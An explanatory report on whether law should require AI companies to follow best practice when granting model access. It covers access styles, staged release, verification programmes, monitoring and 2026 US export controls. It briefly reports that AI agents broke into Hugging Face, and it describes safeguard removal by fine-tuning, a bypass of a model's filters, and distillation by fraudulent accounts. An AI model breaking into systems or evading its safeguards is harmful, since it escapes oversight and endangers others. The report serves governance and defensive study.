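# Requiring AI Companies by Law to Follow Best Practices When They Give Access to Their Models

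## What access to an AI model means and why governments might regulate it

Companies that build large AI models decide who may use them and how. A company can offer the same model to anyone through a chat window, to paying customers through a programming interface, to a government laboratory on its own computers, or to the public as a download that anybody can copy. These are all forms of model access, and they affect what people can do with a model almost as much as its abilities do. Until recently, developers made these choices alone. Governments are now interested in them, partly because the most capable models can help with computer intrusion or biological weapons as well as with medicine and software, and partly because a company can't take back a model once the public has downloaded it.

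### What a developer chooses

Much of the vocabulary for model access comes from *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, a position paper by Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) that splits access into three elements. "Model aspects" are the things a developer can share: the model's outputs, its code, its training data, or its weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work). "Access styles" are what a recipient may do with them: query the model, inspect its internals, fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) or modify it outright. "Access groups" are the recipients, who range from the company's own staff through governments, auditors, business partners and academic researchers to the general public. The paper defines model access governance as the process of deciding which groups should have which styles of access to which aspects, and in what circumstances.

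A developer can set these elements separately. It might give the weights to a government safety institute, let trusted researchers fine-tune the model through an interface, and offer everyone else a chat window. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, call the whole set an access regime. A law that treated a model's release as a single event would miss most of these decisions.

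Staff are on the list of groups because limiting a model to internal use is also an access decision, and not an obviously safe one. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that people at both companies have debated whether to keep the strongest future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and unreleased models were behind the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

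The categories also overlap, because a developer that shares only a model's outputs may reveal somewhat more than that. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that outsiders with only an ordinary programming interface can work out characteristics of a model, extract some of its training data, or distil it, which means training another model on its answers.

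### One model, offered three ways

Suppose a developer has a model that programs well and refuses to write malicious software, and first offers it as a public chat service. Everything users type passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can filter requests, keep logs, close accounts, and fix a fault for all users at once by changing its single copy of the model. It can also switch the service off. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that Anthropic suspended two models for every customer in June 2026 after a US government directive. Switching off the service prevents users from getting more code from the model, but does not recover code they have already copied.

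Next the developer lets customers fine-tune the model. A bank uploads thousands of samples of its own software, and the developer trains a private version that follows the bank's habits. This version still runs on the developer's machines, so the developer can still log its use and shut it off. But the customer is now changing how the model behaves, and one with bad intentions could upload examples that train it to stop refusing to write malicious software. The bank could do some of the same damage by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, often without standard tests detecting it.

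The developer can inspect a fine-tuned model before anyone uses it. Egler (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an AI agent to do this. The agent received the customer's training data and the model before and after tuning, and returned a risk score. In more than 1,400 audits, covering eight kinds of attack and five harmless fine-tuned models, it could detect even attacks hidden in a cipher, which had evaded content filters and safety tests. It still had difficulty judging subtle, unintended damage from harmless fine-tuning.

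Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without filters or logs, train it to stop refusing requests, and share the altered copy. A licence may forbid all this, though Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military users used Meta's models despite licence terms against it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists what the developer gives up, including the ability to see how people use the model, trace misuse to its source, and reliably label AI-generated content. Fixes reach only those who choose to install them. Websites can take the file down, which deters casual users but does not remove copies that people have already saved. The developer therefore cannot undo the release, whereas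 it could have kept the model closed and published the weights later.

The largest open-weight models take so much computing power and skill to run and alter that Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Downloading a model also lets honest users do things that hosted services do not. The bank can keep its customers' records on its own premises, and a researcher can study the model's internals directly. A large part of the appeal for both is that the download is permanent, so neither the developer nor a government pressuring the developer can cut them off.

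The three offers are part of a wider range of access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, lists seven levels, from a model that no outsider can access to one whose weights, data and code anyone may use without restriction.

### Too much access and too little

Kembery and colleagues argue that developers can give either too much access or too little. Too much can make a model easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its safeguards, and attackers might then use an unprotected older model to break into a newer one. Downloadable copies cross borders and stay in circulation indefinitely. Officials also lose track of who is using the model and for what, so initial openness can leave everyone knowing less about how people use it later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight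 models as a matter of shared international interest for much the same reason, since a release in one country creates risks for every country.

The harms of too little access are harder to see because they are mostly missed benefits. Some useful applications are never built. Speakers of less common languages, who may depend on someone fine-tuning a model for them, get a worse product. A small number of people make the decisions about the technology. Safety research also slows down, and Kembery and colleagues think the timing could matter a good deal, because if present models are fairly harmless and later ones are not, researchers need access now.

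After OpenAI's agents recently broke into Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything non-public.

It is less clear how much access would have been enough. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying their access to a model's internals, the number of queries they could make and their computing capacity. Extra queries and capacity helped more than access to the internals when estimating whether a model treats two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer that passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Both experiments used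 small models built for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier systems. Still, the results suggest that a law requiring "full access" for auditors should also specify what the audit is for.

In 2024 Kembery and colleagues conceded that data on the harms on either side were generally lacking and that much of the work rested on theoretical risks and benefits. One approach, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is to estimate marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger from models and tools already available. The report warns that this is complex in practice and that a series of small increases can add up to a large one. It judges that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the risks for models too weak to be dangerous, so the argument is most difficult for the most capable models.

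### The proposal for a law

Kembery and colleagues make recommendations to testing bodies, companies, governments and international organisations. They ask governments first to support evaluations and research. They suggest that governments consider regulation later, in eighteen months or more, such as a national law requiring AI companies to follow best practices in responsible access governance.

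The paper does not say which companies the requirement would cover, which practices count, who decides that a practice is "best", or what happens to a company that does not comply, so a legislator could not enact the proposal as it stands. These omissions are reasonable in a paper meant to launch a field of research, and its survey of the law at the time found no major legislation that explicitly distinguished between styles of access.

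Kembery and Reed describe the practices in more detail, though they write for companies rather than lawmakers. They want each developer to adopt a "Responsible Access Policy". The developer would test what its model can do under each style of access, assess the skills and resources of each group of users, and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing access. It would record the results in a grid, with a row for each group, such as auditors or the public, and a column for each style of access, such as chat or download. Each cell would show whether the evidence favours giving that group that style of access, counts against it, or is insufficient. Kembery and Reed ask for special caution over access that the developer cannot take back. They also say that terms like "research organisation" and "trusted third party" need definitions precise enough for an outsider to notice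 when a company has departed from its procedure.

A requirement to follow best practice also assumes that such practice exists, and at present it exists only in some areas. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to frontier AI or to computing power for it. Nine stated who could apply. Six did not say how long the access would last, and between five and seven, depending on interpretation, did not say who was liable for its use. This is a small sample from one part of the field, but it is plausible that providers think harder about whom to admit than about what happens afterwards. Some developers also run trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. RUSI describes the terms of such schemes as ad hoc.

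### Why companies may not act unprompted

The most obvious reason to regulate access is that companies have a financial incentive to widen it. Kembery and Reed observe that wider access can bring in more paying customers even when it also helps malicious ones, and directors have legal duties to look after the company's interests. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic responded that it may hold back a model even if doing so harms its own interests.

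Competition is the more serious reason, because it also affects well-meaning companies. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In a post on version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said that some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible without collective action. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the reasoning as a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on every frontier developer and a company that slows down alone falls behind. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a similar provision, which allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first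 confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are substantive, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

Voluntary policies still have value. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first version. But voluntary promises are least reliable when keeping them would most disadvantage a company. A law that binds all competitors would ease the pressure to break such promises, at least among companies the legislature can regulate.

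### How a legal duty could do harm

If a law fines a company for giving access too freely but not for refusing it too often, the company's lawyers will advise it to reject every doubtful applicant, and these will include independent researchers, small firms and foreigners. Large developers can also spread compliance costs over more revenue, and they tend to be present when officials write the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that more than 25 organisations made this complaint about an unpublished US framework for reviewing models, which officials had previewed only to selected companies.

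Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting downloads widens the gap between countries with large computing resources and those without, and may move the risk into unsupervised settings if there is no governed alternative. The paper predicts these effects but does not measure them. Download figures give the argument some support. RUSI notes that the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A country that stops its own developers from publishing weights does not stop its residents from downloading models published elsewhere.

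Regulation also raises the question of who would hold the power that companies lose. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators administer the tiers of access instead of developers. Kembery and colleagues list the abuse of regulatory power among the dangers of centralising these decisions, and RUSI asks what published criteria and what recourse would protect people who are denied a level of access.

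These objections count against a legal duty that only restricts access. A law could equally require a developer to give qualified auditors access, or to explain its decision when it refuses a researcher. Much depends on a few legal terms in the law's wording.

### The legal terms

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, such as the US Congress. A regulation is a binding rule that a government agency makes under a power that a statute gives it. So a statute might order developers to assess the risks before publishing weights, and a regulation might specify the tests. (European usage differs. An EU regulation is itself legislation that binds companies directly, so the EU's AI Act is a regulation in name but does the work of a statute.)

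Guidance is an official explanation of how to comply. It is not binding by itself, but a company that departs from it may have to explain why. A standard here means a detailed specification of how to do something, usually written by an expert body, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. Lawyers also use the word for a loosely worded test such as "reasonable care". Liability is legal responsibility for a breach or a harm, and it can mean paying compensation to an injured person or a penalty to the state.

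Best practice alone has no legal force. OpenAI describes its safety practices, including some that go beyond current legal requirements, in one framework and explains how it meets specific legal obligations in another. The proposal by Kembery and colleagues would turn some voluntary access practices into legal obligations. Whether that can work depends on whether a national law can require companies to follow best practices when they give access to their models, how legislators would write the requirement, and how it would be enforced.

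## The access practices that a law could require

Most of the practices that a law could require already exist somewhere in the industry. Most of the evidence on them comes from cybersecurity, where companies want to give defenders the same abilities they withhold from attackers. There is much less evidence on biology and on companies' control of their own staff.

### Testing each kind of access

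Tests of a model's public version can badly understate what a customer with fewer restrictions will get from it. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reports sending its models requests for advanced hacking work, such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or bypassing a login. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests in its public form and 2.0% with the looser filters that approved defenders get. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from the same model and trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

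OpenAI tested the cyber version separately before launch and gave it the same risk rating as Sol, "High", which is below "Critical". This is roughly what Kembery and Reed ask of developers. But OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself and delayed publishing the detailed safety report until after the launch, so outsiders initially had to take much of the rating on trust.

Test results can also delay a release. OpenAI delayed its Astra model after safety testing showed critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI has since released Astra, with the standard safeguards for most users.

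### Releasing in stages

Anthropic's Mythos models are the best-documented recent case of staged release, in which a developer opens a model to successively larger groups. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding flaws in software, to about 50 organisations through a scheme called Project Glasswing. It added about 150 more in June. In August it let business customers submit code and get back a list of flaws with suggested fixes, without being able to instruct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. In October Anthropic began taking applications for direct access from security teams in general. The public gets Claude Fable, whose current version is the same underlying model with blocks on risky work.

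The stages were meant to give defenders a head start. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page reports that researchers using its models raised 1,885 possible issues across 65 open-source projects but produced only 661 patches, of which the projects' maintainers have accepted 458.

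These numbers show that defenders used the time, but measuring how much harm the delay prevented would require knowing what attackers would have done with earlier access. The head start was likely to be short, since Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards.

### Checking who users are and what they want

Identity checks are now fairly standard for the riskier kinds of access. An individual who applies to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) must show a physical government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images for Anthropic. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI requires individual applicants to its equivalent programme to be adults on a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a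 physical security key.

Purpose is harder to check than identity. If a firm says it tests clients' defences by attacking them, Anthropic asks for independent proof, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a catalogued security flaw. A smaller firm without such proof can show a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. An outsider could check whether Anthropic had followed these criteria, but the criteria establish what work an applicant does, which is only indirect evidence of what it will do with the model.

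There is good evidence that determined users get around weaker checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get access to Claude, which Anthropic did not sell in China. They collected more than 16 million exchanges and trained their own models on them. Resellers supplied many of the accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Fraudsters most often exploited accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which suggests that people can gain access by falsely claiming a worthy purpose.

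Some people who evade the rules are not hostile. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) links the market in resold access partly to researchers who cannot afford the official prices or who live in countries where the companies do not sell. The fraud figures cover Anthropic's services in general, so they are weak evidence of how well the stricter checks on security professionals work.

### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

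Anthropic chose Glasswing's members mainly by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of the organisations added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The launch partners listed on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page include Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Members received access to the model and a share of up to $100 million in usage credits. Those who joined in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

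One of the original conditions in Anthropic's contracts limited what members could tell others about the flaws they found. Quartz (2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a member of the US Congress, objected that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks. Anthropic relented, and Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that members may now inform other firms, government agencies, software maintainers, journalists and the public. A law that required companies to attach conditions to access would need to account for the possibility that some conditions make people less safe.

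Glasswing members are now moving into the top tier of the Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's counterpart, Daybreak, has two tiers. The table gives the main terms that Anthropic and OpenAI set.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Identity check; multi-factor login |
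| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems; developing exploits | Proof of professional work; background checks; devices the organisation controls |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some general models | Approval; internal use only |
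| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security testing, with specialised cyber models | Separate approval and stronger verification; further approval for the newest cyber model |

Both companies restrict users to systems they own or have permission to test. Both also forbid customers to pass on their access, although each has a separate route for approved security products and services. Daybreak is the larger scheme by the published figures. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports thousands of users across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces and promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support.

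The published criteria still leave the companies a lot of discretion. One of OpenAI's criteria is an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a rejected applicant would find hard to contest. An earlier version of Anthropic's programme page lists reasons for refusal, including the legal environment in which an organisation operates and the risk that somebody could divert the model or compel access to it. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, while OpenAI counts defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users. So the two companies that have done most to develop trusted access disagree about who should have it. They may not make the final decision, either. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays a report that the government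 must approve their partner lists, though the White House disputes the report.

It is unknown how often these programmes turn away people they should admit. Neither company's programme page gives the number of rejected applicants. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days but describes no way to appeal to anyone else. There is better evidence that the models themselves wrongly refuse requests. Axios reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, and OpenAI acknowledges that its filters can block legitimate defensive work.

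Biology has the same problem and fewer systems for dealing with it. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, recommends giving verified scientists access to some of the restricted material under institutional oversight. It noted in July that nobody had systematically deployed such verification for AI and biosecurity. Anthropic now runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, so this is starting to change.

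### Monitoring use and withdrawing access

Anthropic by default keeps records of all use of its Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. It exempts some customers with strict confidentiality needs, and is building a system that would store and scan the records on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI does not exempt Daybreak users from storage by default.

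Monitoring helped Anthropic trace the fraudulent accounts. Its staff compared network addresses, payment methods and request timing, and attributed each campaign to a particular company. They caught one campaign while it was still running, but that campaign produced over 13 million exchanges, so even detection can come after much of the damage.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of a running model. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already has in production. The ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates and that the user has low or medium skill. None of the twenty was adequate against a state-level operator running a model itself. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person who re-rated seven of the methods agreed exactly on five. Ansari also notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes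 on users' privacy much more than monitoring model training does.

The companies can withdraw access as well as refuse it. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end a customer's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its permitted number of users in the two higher tiers, all its workspaces automatically lose the special access until it is back within the limit. OpenAI gave individual members of Daybreak until October 1, 2026 to adopt physical security keys or lose their access. Withdrawal works poorly against a reseller with thousands of spare accounts, though it works well against a known customer with something to lose.

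### Deciding when to release weights

Most of these controls end once a developer publishes the weights, which leaves little besides testing beforehand and the choice of what to publish.

The Partnership on AI developed *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* with industry, universities and civil society. A developer selects one of three types of model and one of four types of release, and receives a list of "baseline" practices, which are the suggested minimum, and "recommended" practices, which go further. For narrow, low-risk models with open weights, the baseline includes building in safety features that others cannot easily remove, where applicable. Testing whether further training could defeat those features is only recommended, as is a licence that prohibits harmful uses. Under the guidance, developers should also decide in advance when not to release a model.

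Its authority comes from the range of people who agreed to it, not from measurements of what the practices achieve. It gives legislators useful evidence of what informed people accept, but only weak evidence that the practices prevent harm.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a stricter approach that divides AI systems into three tiers. Systems for learning would have deliberately limited abilities, and anyone could download them or use them anonymously. Users of systems for exploration (research and development) would have to register and identify themselves, with requirements that increase with the system's capability. Frontier systems would be available only to vetted organisations, with full records of use and no public download.

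A system's tier depends on its capability, how independently it acts, the field in which people use it, and its declared purpose together with its safety record. If these factors indicate different tiers, the highest one applies to the whole system. A moderately capable agent that can obtain resources or create further agents on its own could therefore fall into the frontier tier, and a developer could not avoid the stricter rules by labelling a powerful model educational.

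The proposal rests on argument and on earlier experiments in removing safeguards. In one experiment, researchers stripped the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Such results are strong evidence that testing the published model reveals little about how the altered copies people may use will behave. They don't show that three tiers would reduce misuse, or that the reduction would be worth the lost research and competition. In another cited experiment, researchers removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service, so hosting alone is not enough to protect a model's safeguards.

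There is no consensus on open weights for a law to adopt. The paper notes that Anthropic and OpenAI favour keeping frontier models closed, while Meta, NVIDIA and Hugging Face favour open weights. It also cites a 2024 US government report that found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time. Models have since become far more capable, so the finding is a weaker guide to present policy, but this does not settle where a limit should go.

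### Staff, contractors and outside examiners

Vetting customers does not help if people can reach the model through the company's suppliers. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's habits. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic found no sign that its core systems were affected. Still, the group bypassed the selection process, and a law that regulated only customers' access would not have covered access through a contractor.

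This is one incident, and there is little public evidence on how well AI companies control their own employees' access. Other industries already have suitable controls. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several that would protect a company when it gives access to outside evaluators: accounts that expire automatically, permission to see only what the task requires, and records of who opened which files. The same measures would suit staff and contractors.

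The paper's main criticism is that outside evaluators get too little access. Companies often let them query the model but not examine its internals. They also often tell evaluators little about how the model works and give them days for testing when weeks would be better. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Short, shallow tests can miss dangerous abilities, and can also exaggerate them because evaluators have no time to recheck doubtful results.

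Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators. The lowest lets evaluators put questions to the model and gives them minimal information about it, which might suit a small update. The middle level adds partial access to the model's internals and substantial information about it, for releases with a large jump in ability. The highest gives evaluators full access to the internals and lets them fine-tune the model, for cases where the decision to release depends on the results. An evaluator with deeper access could leak trade secrets or misuse a version of the model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with technical and legal controls, though some of the privacy-protecting tools they have in mind are not yet efficient enough for large-scale use.

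### What an order to follow best practice would achieve

Some of these practices have wide enough support, at least among companies that host their models, and are specific enough for a regulator to check. They include verifying customers' identities, storing records for a set period, testing a less restricted version before offering it, and requiring a secure login. A legal duty to follow them could work reasonably well, and would mainly affect companies that do less than Anthropic and OpenAI. But companies could meet the legal requirement with checks that fraudsters easily pass. The details also change quickly. Anthropic currently lets Defense Access customers use sign-in keys for software if they replace them every seven days, but it will ban these keys from December 15, 2026, so a statute that copied the current rule would soon be out of date.

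Other practices have support mainly because their wording is vague. Hardly anyone objects to giving access in proportion to risk, releasing models in stages, or giving evaluators "appropriate" access, but companies can interpret each of these very differently. For example, a developer could wait a week or six months between stages, and either would count as staged release. A law requiring companies to follow best practice would let each one choose its own interpretation, at least until a regulator or court rejected it.

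The phrase "best practice" can refer to the least demanding option. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that appropriate access for evaluators may mean best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues match these terms to their own three levels of access, with "best practice" as the lowest, in which evaluators can only question the model and receive minimal information. Their reading is unofficial, but it is natural if best practice means what good companies ordinarily do now.

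Informed practitioners disagree about releasing frontier weights and about whether military and police suppliers should receive the most dangerous capabilities. If the law only required developers to follow best practice, they would not know what to do in either case. Legislators who want a particular answer will have to put it in the law or name the body that decides.

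## What governments can already do, and the limits on their power

The US executive branch has been making some of these choices since June 2026, although Congress has passed no law giving it the job. It has used an executive order, an export-control letter, private requests and a public pledge. Only the letter legally bound a company, and it was in force for eighteen days.

### From a voluntary order to an export ban

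President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. An executive order tells federal agencies how to use the powers they have, but it can't give them new powers over private companies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

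All of this is voluntary. The order cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws, and it includes a clause disclaiming any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a licence requirement anyway without a statute. But the clause limits only what agencies may do under that section of the order, not their powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

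Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on June 9. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards that got it to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government sent a letter on June 12 barring all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

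This kind of document, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, lets Commerce tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. Other agencies did not formally review it first. The Commerce official in charge of export controls told a House committee that the law required no such review (S&P Global, 2026).

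The two sides also disagreed about the facts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who said the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass exposed only minor flaws. Its report *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the government's letter contained no technical evidence to counter them.

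Commerce loosened the controls on June 26, when it let a group of trusted US organisations use Mythos again, and lifted them on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company also agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most advanced models. The June 2 order had presented such access as voluntary, but Anthropic offered it while negotiating the removal of a binding restriction.

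### Whether access is an export

The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls both uses novel. The military-intelligence rule, for instance, concerns specific countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied equally to Canadians.

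The harder problem is whether a customer who types a question into a chat window receives an export. Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. This rule applies to a foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the model's weights, but a customer receives only the model's answers. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the government lacked this power.

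Commerce could reply that access eventually gives the technology away, because a rival can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If sharing object code isn't a controlled release despite that risk, it is hard to see why the risk of copying should make access to a model one.

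Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. He suggests that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if someone needs them to develop something such as a controlled hacking tool. That argument justifies blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, and whether they worked is disputed.

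No court has ruled on any of this, so the theory is still available to the government. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that the company dropped the case after access returned. The 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the general statute on judicial review of agencies, so a future challenger would have to argue that Commerce went beyond the act altogether or violated the Constitution.

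The executive has other powers it could try. The Commerce Department could publish a general control on models above some technical threshold, which Mayer Brown thinks would at least make clear to all developers which rules apply to them. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but it has an exemption for "informational materials" that might include a model's answers. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial supply, to make developers report their safety tests, but Trump ended that requirement. These powers let a president block certain transfers or demand certain information, but they are poorly suited to making a developer adopt a sound procedure for deciding who gets access.

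### Requests, an unpublished framework and a pledge

In late June two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. There is no sign that officials cited a statute. OpenAI released the model to around 20 partners on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company said publicly that it had agreed to a request and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI released the model generally in July.

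In the same month, the White House started Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities of the kind that the June order called for. In connection with Gold Eagle, The Next Web relayed the CNBC report, based on two anonymous sources, of government approval for the partner lists of Project Glasswing and Daybreak. Anthropic's published terms support part of the report, since applicants for its most restricted tier go through a review that involves the government, but such a review does not amount to a government veto over every partner.

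Officials finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, found that the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it, or when companies would use it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the framework would exempt cheaper open models. If it does, it leaves out a kind of release that developers cannot reverse, though presumably for weaker models. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed unknowns including which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with other governments.

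In the latest step, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a pledge called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House in late September. They promised internal controls on their models, independent audits, and a board committee to review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

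The companies' pledges had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form a safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges are still voluntary. The pledges also have little to do with access, since a company could keep all of them and still give its most dangerous model to anyone it chose.

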